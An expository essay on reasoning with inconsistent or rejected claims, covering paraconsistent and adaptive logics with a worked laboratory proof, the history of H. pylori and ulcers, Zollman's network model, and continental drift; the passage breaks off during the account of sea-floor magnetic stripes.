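On two sets of factual questions, asking the model separately whether it could verify a statement and whether it could refute it improved a measure of accuracy by roughly 6 percentage points over asking a single question. One drawback was that the program gave no verdict when the two answers conflicted or when the model could neither verify nor refute the statement. The program also stores the model's verdict on each basic statement permanently, because the proof method requires fixed values. This keeps the reasoning stable, but a mistaken verdict would remain until someone cleared it.

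### The cost of giving up disjunctive syllogism

Preventing explosion also rules out some good inferences. Suppose a mixture of compounds J and K blocked E, so at least one of them does, and an assay then shows that J doesn't. A chemist would conclude that K does. This doesn't follow in Belnap's logic, because "J blocks E" might have the value B (both true and false), and then "J or K blocks E" and "J does not block E" would both be designated even if K had no effect. Because this rule, called disjunctive syllogism, fails in general, the program can't rely on it even when nobody has reported evidence that J blocks E.

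Writing the rule as an "if" statement doesn't help when "if A, then C" is only shorthand for "not A, or C". *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (2022) shows that A and "not A, or C" do not entail C when A has the value B. The same inference fails in Priest's logic. A laboratory program that applies rules such as "if a lot has expired, its results are unreliable" would therefore need another kind of conditional.

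One repair, from a line of work that the Brazilian logician Newton da Costa began, is to add a symbol, ∘, so that ∘A means that A is consistent. Given ∘A, the program may use disjunctive syllogism on A as usual, and a contradiction about A would again entail everything. But somebody has to supply ∘A. The Belgian logician Diderik Batens instead developed adaptive logics, which presume that each statement is consistent until a proof shows otherwise.

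### A proof that withdraws a line and restores it

An adaptive logic has three parts: a set of rules that always apply, a list of abnormalities (usually contradictions), and a strategy for deciding which conclusions to withdraw when abnormalities turn up. *Towards the Unification of Inconsistency Handling Mechanisms* (Batens, 2000) uses a weak paraconsistent logic called CLuN for the rules that always apply. A proof can also use other classical steps, such as disjunctive syllogism, but each line that uses one is marked with the statements that have to be consistent for the step to hold.

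If a condition appears to have failed, Batens marks the line as OUT. Under his reliability strategy, the program finds the disjunctions of contradictions it has derived without any conditions. It ignores a disjunction if it has also derived a shorter one made from some of the same contradictions. It then marks every line whose condition includes a statement from one of the remaining disjunctions.

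The proof below starts from six laboratory records. The statement j is "J blocks E", k is "K blocks E", s is "sample 12 is pure J" and f is "sample 12 failed its purity check". The formula !j stands for the contradiction j ∧ ¬j, and !s stands for s ∧ ¬s.

| Line | Statement | Basis | Condition | Line 7 at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | j ∨ k | A mixture of J and K blocked E | None | |
| 2 | ¬j | An assay of J was negative | None | |
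| 3 | s | The label on sample 12 | None | |
| 4 | j ∨ ¬s | Sample 12 blocked E | None | |
| 5 | f | The purity check | None | |
| 6 | f → ¬s | A sample that fails the check isn't pure | None | |
| 7 | k | Lines 1 and 2 | j is consistent | Unmarked |
| 8 | !j ∨ !s | Lines 2, 3 and 4 | None | Marked |
| 9 | ¬s | Lines 5 and 6 | None | Marked |
| 10 | !s | Lines 3 and 9 | None | Unmarked |

Line 7 contains the chemist's conclusion, derived on the condition that there is no contradiction about J. Line 8 then shows that there is a contradiction about either J or sample 12. According to line 4, either J blocks E, which contradicts line 2, or the sample isn't pure J, which contradicts line 3. The program can't yet determine whether the contradiction is about J or the sample. Because it might be about J, the program marks line 7.

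Line 9 follows without a condition because CLuN, unlike Belnap's logic, has a conditional that always allows this step. Line 10 establishes a contradiction about the sample alone. This replaces the longer disjunction on line 8, leaving no grounds to suspect a contradiction about J. The program therefore removes the mark from line 7, and "K blocks E" is available again.

No new record arrived between lines 7 and 10. The program had the purity check from the start but had not yet worked out its consequences. A conclusion can therefore disappear and return because of further reasoning alone, although learning of a failed purity check would have had the same effect.

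Marking line 7 does not delete it. Batens allows a program to keep deriving statements from a marked line, and those statements inherit the line's condition. If the program had inferred from line 7 that K's chemical family was worth testing, that conclusion would have gone OUT and come back when "K blocks E" did.

The reliability strategy is cautious. Suppose another record also supported k, this time on the condition that s is consistent. At line 8, the program would mark both derivations of k, because it treats both j and s as unreliable. Batens's other main strategy, minimal abnormality, assumes no more contradictions than the premises require. Line 8 requires a contradiction in only one of j and s, and k can still be derived on the condition that the other is consistent, so k would stay.

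An unmarked line may still be marked later. A conclusion counts as finally derived under reliability only if every finite continuation of the proof that marks it can be continued further so that the mark is removed. A program can't always establish this, because the set of final conclusions may be undecidable for statements about "all" or "some" objects. In *On a Partial Decision Method for Dynamic Proofs*, Batens gives a goal-directed procedure for the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not".

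### Reasoning from consistent subsets

Another way to avoid explosion is to keep the classical rules but never apply them to an inconsistent set of premises. Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed a method of this kind in 1970. A program finds the maximal consistent subsets of its premises, which are the consistent subsets that would become inconsistent if any omitted premise were added. It then compares the classical consequences of each subset.

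Lines 1 to 4 of the proof have three such subsets, each of which leaves out one premise:

| Premise left out | What follows about J and K |
|---|---|
| ¬j | J blocks E; nothing follows about K |
| s | J doesn't block E, so K does |
| j ∨ ¬s | J doesn't block E, so K does |

A strong consequence follows from every subset, and a weak consequence follows from at least one. "K blocks E" is therefore weak but not strong. The weak consequences also include both "J blocks E" and "J does not block E", so a program shouldn't use them all as premises for further reasoning. An argued consequence is a weak consequence whose negation is not a weak consequence. "K blocks E" is an argued consequence because no subset implies that K doesn't block E.

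Adding the purity check, lines 5 and 6, gives five maximal consistent subsets. Two of them leave out ¬j and imply nothing about K, so "K blocks E" is still not a strong consequence, although the adaptive proof had restored it. The largest subset leaves out only the label on sample 12 and implies that K blocks E. A version of the method that uses only the largest subsets would therefore accept this conclusion. However, counting premises is a crude way to weigh evidence, because ten records copied from one faulty assay would count as ten premises.

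The results also depend on how the program divides its information into records. If one record states both that J doesn't block E and that lot 9 is fresh, a conflict over J can remove the whole record from a subset, and "lot 9 is fresh" is then no longer a strong consequence. In Belnap's logic, "lot 9 is fresh" still follows from the record, whatever other sources report about J.

The preface paradox shows a larger difference. Suppose an author's claims are consistent with one another but not with the author's belief that at least one of them is false. Each maximal consistent subset then omits either one of the claims or that belief. No individual claim follows from every such subset, so none is a strong consequence. Belnap's logic keeps every claim, because a premise always follows from itself.

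Batens showed that each of Rescher and Manor's consequence relations matches an adaptive logic if a translation first turns every premise into something the program accepts only on a condition. For strong consequences, the matching logic uses the minimal abnormality strategy. With an adaptive logic, a program can start drawing provisional conclusions without first finding all the maximal consistent subsets, which can be difficult.

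A ranking can resolve some conflicts that these methods leave open. Roos (2024), in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, draws conclusions from preferred maximal consistent subsets. If the chemists trusted the label on sample 12 less than the other three records in lines 1 to 4, the preferred subset would leave out the label, and "K blocks E" would follow. Johnson and Shapiro's reconsideration uses a ranking in a similar way. When no single premise in a conflict ranks lowest, Roos's method considers removing each of the lowest-ranked ones, so several subsets can remain.

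### What the logic adds to a sorted store

A store that separates active from inactive claims avoids the simplest route to explosion. In Doyle's system, "K blocks E" can stay in the store marked OUT, so the program doesn't use it as a premise. The store can also record that the chemists once proposed it without contradicting the claim that it is false. Keeping rejected hypotheses therefore doesn't by itself require a paraconsistent logic.

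Paraconsistent logic is useful when active claims contradict each other. Some contradictions go unnoticed because nobody has yet derived them, as with the purity check. Others are known but can't be resolved until someone repeats an assay. Until a contradiction is resolved, a program that reasons classically from all its active claims can derive any conclusion. A paraconsistent program can still use the claims not in dispute, and an adaptive logic restores many of the ordinary inferences that Belnap's logic gives up.

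Paraconsistent logic's protection matters most in programs that apply formal rules exhaustively. The small language models that Poikarayil and colleagues tested responded to contradictory prompts with obsolete answers, not arbitrary ones. Labeling an entry in an agent's memory as contested could help prevent obsolete answers, but only if the model uses the label.

A program may also need to work with a rejected hypothesis before anyone accepts it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method called Chunk and Permeate, which divides inconsistent premises into consistent groups and lets only specified conclusions pass between them. Early calculus shows why this can be useful. To find the rate of change of x², mathematicians treated a tiny quantity dx as non-zero so they could divide by it, which gave 2x + dx. They then treated dx as zero and got 2x. The two assumptions would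 have let them prove anything if used together without restriction. Similarly, the laboratory program could assume in a separate group that K blocks E, work out what a new assay should show, and pass only that prediction to the chemists.

None of these logics can determine which of two conflicting assays is wrong. Rescher considered recognizing an ambiguity a task for logic, but wrote that "its resolution is inevitably an extralogical matter". Belnap's values are particularly limited here because they don't record the number or source of reports. Ten positive assays and one negative give the same value, B, as one of each.

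*Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science* (2025) credits Belnap with separating two ways of ordering the values. One runs from false to true, and the other from less information to more, with N at the bottom, T and F in the middle and B at the top. A new report can leave a statement's value unchanged or move it up the second order, but never down. If the notice about lot 7 discredits the only negative assay, K should go back from B to T, and the program still needs the separate reports and their links to make that change.

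## Stomach ulcers: a question closed by one negative study

The history of peptic ulcers includes a real case similar to the expired reagent. Peptic ulcers are open sores in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. The main cause is infection with a spiral bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and antibiotics can cure it. Researchers had seen spiral bacteria in stomachs since the nineteenth century, yet until the 1980s doctors mostly treated ulcers by reducing stomach acid. Most ulcer researchers had stopped considering bacteria before 1954, although the usual explanation for the delay is a large study published that year. The study's method was weak, and it is said to have found no bacteria because the investigator used the wrong stain.

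### Sightings that nobody connected

The anatomist Giulio Bizzozero described spiral organisms in the stomachs of dogs in 1893. According to Freedberg and Barron's *The Presence of Spirochetes In Human Gastric Mucosa* (1940), Krienitz found them in patients with stomach cancer in 1906. Barry Marshall later collected the larger counts in his letter to *The Lancet*, one of two published as Warren and Marshall's *Unidentified curved bacilli on gastric epithelium in active chronic gastritis* (1983). In 1938 Doenges had found the organisms in 43% of 242 human stomachs at autopsy, but most of the tissue was too decomposed to tell whether it was diseased.

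Freedberg and Barron avoided that problem by examining tissue that surgeons had removed from 35 patients. They used a silver stain, which turns the bacteria black, and after a long search found them in 37% of the specimens. Because the bacteria were in or near ulcers and tumors, the two doctors concluded that the bacteria had settled in tissue that was already damaged. According to a history in *Helicobacter pylori* (2001), edited by Mobley, Mendz and Hazell, some listeners at their presentation recalled ulcers that had healed while patients were taking heavy metals for syphilis. These metals included bismuth, which also kills *H. pylori*.

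Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, conducted the negative study. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) reports that he examined 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy. Palmer took samples with a suction instrument, without being able to see where in the stomach it was. He stained them with hematoxylin and eosin, the ordinary stain for tissue, and found no spiral bacteria. He concluded that the organisms came from the mouth and multiplied in the stomach only after death or close to an ulcer.

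Signs of the bacteria kept appearing after 1954. In the late 1950s Charles Lieber and a colleague studied urease, an enzyme in the stomach that turns urea into ammonia. Earlier researchers had assumed that the stomach lining made it. Lieber's patients had much less ammonia and more urea after taking the antibiotic tetracycline, which suggested that bacteria made the enzyme. Susumu Ito of Harvard published a clear electron microscope image of a spiral bacterium in 1967. In 1975 Steer and Colin-Jones saw bacteria in 80% of patients with stomach ulcers, but the only organism they could grow was *Pseudomonas*, possibly a contaminant.

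According to the history in *Helicobacter pylori*, doctors who treated ulcers generally didn't know about the research on spiral bacteria. The observations were in libraries, but nothing linked them to ulcers, which they could have explained.

### A treatment without a bacterium

John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in Greece, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958. Kimball Atwood tells his story in Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, relying on a sympathetic biographical account. Lykoudis's pill combined three antibacterial drugs with vitamin A, and he claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. The next year he asked the Greek health ministry for a trial in which 50 patients would take his pill and 50 would get conventional treatment. The authorities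 refused, and in 1968 a medical disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas.

Little of his evidence is usable today. His notes cover thousands of patients but don't record what happened to each one, and no copy of the rejected paper survives. His biographers think the treatment worked, partly because doctors now know that bacteria cause ulcers. That inference is reasonable, but because it partly relies on the bacterial explanation, his cases add little independent support for it.

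Atwood thinks the authorities treated Lykoudis unfairly, but sees a serious weakness in his case. Lykoudis never saw, grew or identified the bacterium, and antibiotics have side effects that make it risky to prescribe them for an infection that may not exist. About 30% of ulcers healed in patients who took a placebo, so testimonials couldn't show that the pill worked. The trial Lykoudis proposed could have shown whether it did, and nobody needed to believe him to run it.

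### Warren and Marshall

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed a blue line on the surface of some inflamed stomach tissue. Under higher magnification he saw that the line was made up of small curved bacteria, as *Helicobacter pylori, a carcinogen of gastric cancer* recounts. Flexible endoscopes had recently given him good samples from living patients, and a silver stain made the bacteria much easier to see. By 1983 he had found them in 135 specimens. They were present in about half of the hospital's routine stomach biopsies and in almost every case of active chronic gastritis, inflammation in which certain white blood cells invade the stomach lining.

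Marshall joined him in 1981 while training in internal medicine. They gave tetracycline to one man with gastritis, and his inflammation cleared. One recovery proved little, so they began a study of 100 patients having endoscopy. They took tissue from each patient, well away from any ulcer. The laboratory threw out the first 34 cultures after two days because nothing had grown. The next one stayed in the incubator over the Easter holiday of 1982, and the slow-growing bacteria finally appeared.

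In *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis*, Marshall and Warren (1984) reported finding curved bacteria in 58 of 100 patients and growing them from 11. The bacteria were present in 38 of 40 patients with active gastritis, but in only 2 of 31 with no inflammation. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers and 18 of the 22 with stomach ulcers had them. The link with gastritis remained when Marshall and Warren excluded patients with ulcers, which counts against the older view that the bacteria merely settled around ulcers. They believed the bacteria caused gastritis and probably ulcers, but acknowledged that a study of this kind could not prove it.

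| Investigators | Material | Method | Spiral or curved bacteria found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doenges, 1938 | 242 stomachs at autopsy | Examination after death | 43% |
| Freedberg and Barron, 1940 | 35 surgical specimens | Silver stain | 37% |
| Palmer, 1954 | 1,180 people | Hematoxylin and eosin | None |
| Marshall and Warren, 1984 | 100 endoscopy patients | Silver and Gram stains | 58% |

Proof required trials in which doctors removed the bacteria and watched whether the ulcers came back. For about five years the results were disappointing because the available drugs often failed to clear the infection. In one large trial they cleared it in only about a quarter of patients. Later combinations did better. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) reports that bismuth with the antibiotic metronidazole cleared the infection in 80% of patients, and that about 90% of duodenal ulcers were cured once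 the bacteria were gone. The cure rate was lower for stomach ulcers, 35% of which come from aspirin and similar drugs.

In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health concluded that the infection plays an important part in causing ulcers and recommended antibiotics. Warren and Marshall received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

### What had closed the question

In his 1983 letter, Marshall asked why nobody had seen the bacteria before and looked for an answer in the earlier studies. He pointed out that Palmer had not used a silver stain, so his failure to find bacteria was not surprising. In Pollock's terms, Marshall had found an undercutting defeater for Palmer's conclusion.

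The record of Palmer's method therefore did allow Marshall to find the weak point, but only after 29 years. Freedberg and Barron had already emphasized silver staining in 1940, in a paper that Palmer cited. In the laboratory example, this would be like having both the lot number and the notice of its expiry on file, with nobody comparing them. Warren's slides gave Marshall a reason to make the comparison.

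Palmer's stain may not fully explain his result. Marshall and Warren compared a silver stain with the Gram stain, a standard test for bacteria, in 96 patients. They found bacteria in 56 patients; the silver stain showed them in 55 of the 56, and the Gram stain in 33. Palmer used a different stain, and Warren found the bacteria difficult to see with it. But if about half of Palmer's patients were infected, even a stain that missed nine infections in ten should have given him dozens of positive samples.

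The history in *Helicobacter pylori* treats the error as unexplained, but suggests that Palmer may have been looking for a different kind of organism. The sampling site could also have mattered, because the bacteria live mainly in the antrum, the lower part of the stomach, and Palmer couldn't see where his instrument was taking samples. Anyone checking the study would have needed a record of both the sampling site and the stain.

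It is also doubtful that Palmer's study closed the question. Radomski and colleagues searched 162 English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed it in any detail. The string "acid" appeared in 145 of the papers. As early as 1947, the gastroenterologist Rudolf Schindler wrote that nobody had convincingly proved a bacterial cause in a single case of chronic gastritis, according to *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer*.

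Radomski and colleagues give several other reasons for the decline. Edward Rosenow had blamed ulcers on streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, but other researchers could not reproduce his results. Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid could cause ulcers by itself. In 1943 he introduced an operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion, and it worked well. Ulcers surged among soldiers during the Second World War, which encouraged doctors to look for causes in stress and personality.

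The survey covers only English-language papers in one database, and the researchers could not find reliable data on how often other scientists cited Palmer. It also cannot show what would have happened without him. Flexible endoscopes eventually made stomach samples easy to obtain, and his large negative study may have discouraged people from looking for bacteria in them. The evidence fits a smaller role for Palmer, in which he helped keep the question closed after others had already dropped it.

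Correcting the error about the stain in 1955 might not have been enough to reopen the question, because Palmer's result was not the only obstacle. Much of the field had set the hypothesis aside because earlier candidates had failed and other treatments seemed to work, and the correction would have left those reasons in place.

### Did the experts refuse to listen?

In the popular version of the story, an obscure doctor discovers the truth and a complacent profession ignores him. Weintraub (2010), in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, writes that the medical elite "didn't want to hear otherwise". The title refers to Marshall, who deliberately swallowed the bacteria and developed gastritis, not an ulcer. Santos-Dutra, da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Helicobacter pylori*, say the experiment proved the bacterium's role in gastritis. It was strong evidence that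 the bacteria could inflame a healthy stomach, but one person's gastritis could not establish what causes ulcers.

Marshall did meet resistance. In 1983 an Australian gastroenterology meeting accepted 59 of 67 submissions but rejected his, and Thagard writes that many specialists considered the idea preposterous. Walter Peterson, one of the skeptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot" and that he called his opponents the "Acid Mafia". Peterson later wrote a book chapter with Marshall about infections among research volunteers in Dallas.

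But other researchers took up the discovery quickly. *The Lancet* published the letters in 1983 and the full study a year later. McNulty and Skirrow grew the bacterium in England in September 1983, and within a year or so groups in several countries had confirmed the link with gastritis and ulcers. By 1997 scientists had published more than 3,000 papers on it.

Doctors also had reasons to doubt that the bacteria caused ulcers. Drugs that reduced or neutralized acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, although the ulcers usually returned when treatment stopped. The 1984 study showed only an association, and the early antibiotic trials were weak. For about half of the ten years between that study and the 1994 recommendation, nobody had a treatment that reliably removed the bacteria. Thagard explains both the early rejection and the later acceptance by how well the hypothesis fitted with the other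 evidence and beliefs of the time. On this view, most of the delay after 1984 was reasonable.

The delay before 1979 is harder to excuse. Atwood argues that the discovery wasn't possible until flexible endoscopes and better ways of growing delicate bacteria were available. That explains why nobody had grown *H. pylori*, but not why nobody repeated Palmer's study with a silver stain, which pathologists already had, or why the Greek authorities refused a trial of 100 patients. Still, one outsider who was proved right is weak evidence of how often rejected views turn out to be right.

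### Zollman's model of premature agreement

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer case to introduce a more general problem. He accepted the usual story about Palmer and argued that a scientific community can abandon the better of two theories even if each member responds sensibly to the evidence. His model represents scientists as agents choosing between two treatments with unknown success rates. For each treatment, an agent has two numbers, α and β, which work roughly like counts of past successes and failures. Both start at random values between 0 and 4, and the agent's estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β). Each round has three steps:

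1. Every agent uses the treatment with the higher estimate 1,000 times.
2. The agents see their own results and those of their neighbors in a communication network.
3. For each treatment they have seen used, they add the successes to α and the failures to β.

After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether every agent had settled on the better treatment.

A single agent can easily get stuck. Suppose antibiotics work 80% of the time and acid reduction 75%, but the agent starts with estimates of 25% for antibiotics (α = 1, β = 3) and 75% for acid reduction (α = 3, β = 1). It therefore chooses acid reduction. If 750 of the 1,000 uses succeed, its new estimate for acid reduction is 753/1,004, which is still 75%. The agent has learned nothing about antibiotics, so that estimate stays at 25%, and the same thing can happen in every later round.

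The agent still has the better treatment in memory and would switch to it if its estimate of that treatment rose high enough. But an agent working alone gets evidence about a treatment only by using it. A rejected treatment can therefore stay in memory indefinitely with no chance of being chosen again, unless the favored one starts to do badly or a neighbor tries the rejected one.

Bad luck can spread this problem to a whole group. In Zollman's simulations, the two success rates differed by only 0.1 percentage points, or one extra success per 1,000 uses, while chance alone typically moves that count by about 16. If the agents all see the same unlucky results, they may all give up the better treatment, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct them.

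Zollman compared a complete network, in which every agent sees all the results, with a cycle, in which each agent sees only those of two neighbors. The complete network reached agreement faster, but the cycle more often agreed on the better treatment. When he tested every possible network of up to six agents, the more connected networks were less reliable on average.

Stubborn starting beliefs had a similar benefit. When α and β could start in the thousands, 1,000 new results barely changed an estimate, so agents kept using different treatments for longer. The complete network then did best, because its members needed a lot of evidence to change their minds. Combining stubborn agents with sparse communication worked badly, since many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs its members to disagree for a while, but not permanently.

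### How far the result extends

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran an earlier and simpler version of the model with a wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. In this version, the agents already know that one treatment works half the time and have to learn whether the other is slightly better or slightly worse. With ten agents and 1,000 uses per round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. A 52.5% success rate produces 25 extra successes in every 1,000 uses, so chance rarely hides the difference once ten agents pool their results.

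Larger groups also gained less from sparse communication. With 100 agents and the original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. The cycle always found it, but took 1,977 rounds. For most purposes, an improvement of less than one percentage point would not justify waiting almost a hundred times as long.

Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network more reliable than the cycle in this model. They conclude that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small samples and nearly equal options. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, agents sometimes try the option they think is worse. If they do this often enough, the complete network does better.

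The ulcer case doesn't fit these conditions well. Once doctors had drugs that cleared the infection, clearing it had a large advantage over reducing acid, because most duodenal ulcers stayed healed. Palmer's error also differed from those in the model, where misleading results come from bad luck and enough further trials will usually correct them. A hundred more studies with the wrong stain could have repeated his mistake. Somebody had to question the method, and Radomski and colleagues argue that wide circulation of the study gave more people the chance to do so. They also doubt that historians will easily find another case in which too much communication led scientists to abandon a better theory.

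Rosenstock and colleagues prefer remedies that let everyone see all the results. Some researchers can keep testing the less popular option, or a field can require a minimum of evidence before it drops a theory. Lykoudis's proposed trial would have been such a test. With 50 patients in each group, it could not have detected the tiny differences in Zollman's simulations, but it could have detected a large one.

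## Continental drift: a theory that returned in a different form

The hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers returned in much the same form that earlier doctors had dropped, but continental drift returned with a different mechanism. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been a single landmass, and that the pieces had moved apart by pushing through the ocean floor. Most geologists rejected this. Since the late 1960s they have accepted plate tectonics, in which the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates that carry the continents and the ocean floor along together. Geologists now agree with Wegener that the continents moved, but they still reject his claim that the continents pushed through the ocean floor.

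### Wegener's evidence

Geologists already knew that continents now far apart contain similar fossils. They usually explained this by land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. Wegener (1912), in *Die Entstehung der Kontinente* ("The Origin of Continents"), proposed that wherever geologists had assumed a sunken bridge, a continent had instead split and the pieces had drifted apart. His main reason was isostasy, the principle that continents float on denser material, so a bridge of light continental rock could not sink to the deep-sea floor.

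Hoffman (2012), in *The Tooth of Time*, describes the rest of Wegener's case. South America and Africa fit together, and the fit is better along their underwater slopes than along their coastlines. Glaciers had left deposits of Permian age (over 250 million years old) in Australia, South Africa, India and South America. If the continents had always been where they are now, ice must have covered most of the southern hemisphere while leaving no confirmed trace in the north. Wegener's reconstruction brought the deposits together around a south pole near the tip of Africa, in an area no larger than the ice sheets of the recent ice ages. He added more geological detail in a short 1915 book, *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*.

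One deposit, apparently glacial rock near Boston, didn't fit the map that Wegener published with Wladimir Köppen in 1924, which placed it on the ancient equator. The two men questioned both whether the rock was glacial and whether it was as young as geologists thought. Geologists have since assigned it to a much earlier period.

### The objections

Wegener had been misinformed about the strength of the ocean floor. He believed that continental rock melts at a temperature 200 to 300 degrees higher than the rock beneath it, so the continents could be solid while the material around them flowed. By 1929 laboratory work had shown that most continental rocks melt at lower temperatures than basalt, the typical rock of the ocean floor. Wegener had dropped the claim from his 1922 edition, but his theory still required the continents to push through the ocean floor. The forces he suggested, from the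 tides and the Earth's rotation, could move them only if the floor were unrealistically weak.

Wegener also overestimated the speed of drift. He thought Greenland had separated from Europe so recently that the two must still be moving apart by about two meters a year, fast enough for repeated measurements of longitude to detect. According to Hoffman, his date for the separation was at least 100 times too young, which made the speed too high by the same factor. An international longitude survey from 1925 to 1933 found no significant movement. But at two centimeters a year, the continents would have moved only 16 centimeters in that time, too little for the survey to detect, so its result was not evidence against slow movement.

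Other critics objected to how Wegener reasoned. The American geophysicist Harry Fielding Reid wrote in 1922 that science works back from observations to causes, "not by first guessing at the cause and then deducing the phenomena". *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, from India's ocean information service (INCOIS), reproduces his remark. Even if Reid was right about Wegener's method, the glacial deposits were where Wegener said they were.

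### Why Americans were more hostile

In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes rejects the claim that geologists dismissed the theory because it lacked a mechanism. They discussed several mechanisms in the 1920s and early 1930s. The Irish geologist John Joly suggested that heat from radioactivity periodically melted the layer under the continents. Reginald Daly of Harvard thought continents slid downhill over a glassy layer. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that radioactive heat drove slow currents in the mantle, the layer beneath the crust, and that these currents dragged the continents along. Many geologists found Holmes's idea convincing, but American opposition continued.

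Oreskes attributes the hostility to three commitments. One was to the method of multiple working hypotheses, which the Chicago geologist T. C. Chamberlin had named and promoted. As the geology blog Mountain Mystery describes it in *Those who can't, teach…* (2014), investigators should begin with several possible explanations so that they don't become attached to one. American geologists thought Wegener had started with his theory and then looked for evidence to support it.

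Chamberlin's method of comparing several hypotheses was meant to keep rivals under consideration, yet geologists used it as a reason to dismiss continental drift. The method didn't require this, since they could have compared drift with other hypotheses even if Wegener himself had considered no others.

A second commitment was to a particular version of isostasy. American surveyors had predicted the effects of isostasy across the United States very accurately by assuming that mountains stand high because their rock is less dense. The rival view was that the crust beneath them is thicker. Drift would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which contradicted the American model, so geologists kept the model and rejected drift. But geologists had at first taken the accurate predictions as support for isostasy in general, and only later treated them as confirming the American model.

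Geologists also relied on the present as a guide to the past. They inferred ancient climates from fossils, and drift threatened such inferences because a continent in the tropics would not necessarily have had tropical animals. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis offered Americans a way to explain the shared fossils without drift. They proposed that narrow strips of land had risen between the continents and later sunk. The only evidence for most of these strips was the fossils they were supposed to explain, but the idea won wide acceptance.

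Another explanation gives more weight to the missing mechanism. Vine (1966), in *Spreading of the Ocean Floor*, called it one of the main stumbling blocks throughout the controversy. Four years earlier, Hess (1962), in *History of Ocean Basins*, had complained that the older drift hypotheses had no apparent mechanism, and noted that most geologists and geophysicists still didn't accept currents in the mantle. So Holmes had proposed a possible mechanism, but hadn't persuaded most of his colleagues that it was real. The two explanations are compatible. Doubts about the mechanism can help explain why so many geologists rejected drift, but not why Americans were more hostile than Europeans, who had the same physics. Oreskes's account explains that difference better.

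Other historians emphasize less respectable reasons for rejecting drift. Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, disputes the common view that good arguments at a 1926 symposium in New York turned Americans against Wegener. Hoffman quotes the historian Mott Greene, who thought neither side showed signs of having read Wegener carefully.

### Keeping the idea in use

Some geologists continued to work on the hypothesis. Daly persuaded the Carnegie Institution of Washington to fund a 1923 trip to South America by the South African geologist Alexander du Toit, to check whether its rocks matched those of Africa as Wegener had claimed. Du Toit found strong evidence of a match, published his findings in 1927, and brought together the wider evidence for drift in *Our Wandering Continents* in 1937. The book had little effect in North America, but it kept both the observations and the argument connecting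 them in print.

The question also remained in schoolbooks. Fred Vine, whose work later helped settle it, first came across it as a schoolboy in a textbook that discussed the fit of South America and Africa, according to *Geoscientist*'s obituary, *Frederick John Vine* (2025).

Wegener had come close to the modern account himself. In 1912 he suggested that the Atlantic floor was continually tearing open along the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, an underwater mountain range, and that hot material was rising to fill the gap. He later abandoned the idea. Hoffman suspects that the mistake about melting points led him to do so, because if continents could pass easily through the ocean floor, Wegener didn't need the floor to move.

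### Magnetic evidence

New evidence came from magnetism in old rocks. When many rocks form, their magnetic minerals line up with the Earth's field. Their direction shows which way the magnetic pole lay, and their angle to the horizontal shows how far away it was. Rocks of different ages from one continent therefore trace a path for the pole. Kenneth Creer and Edward Irving recall in *Testing Continental Drift* (2012) that Creer, then a research student at Cambridge, saw in 1954 that the pole positions from British rocks formed such a path.

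A single path can't show whether the pole moved or Britain did. If only the pole had moved, rocks of the same age from every continent would point to the same pole position. Researchers tested this by measuring rocks in the Grand Canyon, as *Polar wandering and continental drift* describes. *Ted Irving's early contributions to paleomagnetism* (Frankel, 2014) credits Irving with being the first to draw separate paths for Britain and North America. According to the Open University, the paths of Europe and North America have similar shapes and turn at the same times. They lie apart on today's map, but closing the Atlantic brings them roughly together. By the late 1950s, results from India and Australia also pointed to moving continents.

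Harry Hess of Princeton accepted this evidence and proposed a different kind of movement. If sediment had settled on the ocean floor at about one centimeter per thousand years for four billion years, the layer would now be about 17 kilometers thick after compaction. Surveys found only 1.3 kilometers, which would take about 260 million years to build up. Hess concluded that the ocean floor is young. Mantle material rises at mid-ocean ridges, forms new floor, spreads sideways and eventually sinks again, a process that his colleague Robert Dietz named sea-floor spreading. Hess wrote that this was "not exactly the same as continental drift," since the continents ride passively on the moving mantle.

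He still used the older evidence. He estimated how fast the seafloor was spreading from the geological date for the separation of Africa and South America, about 200 million years ago. That gave two centimeters a year, or one on each side of the ridge.

### Measuring the spread

Ship surveys had found stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism on the ocean floor. Vine and Matthews (1963), in *Magnetic anomalies over oceanic ridges*, explained them by combining sea-floor spreading with reversals of the Earth's magnetic field. New rock at a ridge takes on the direction of the field as it cools. The floor then splits and carries half of that rock away on each side. After the field reverses, the next rock takes on the opposite direction. This should produce stripes parallel to the ridge, with the same pattern on both sides.

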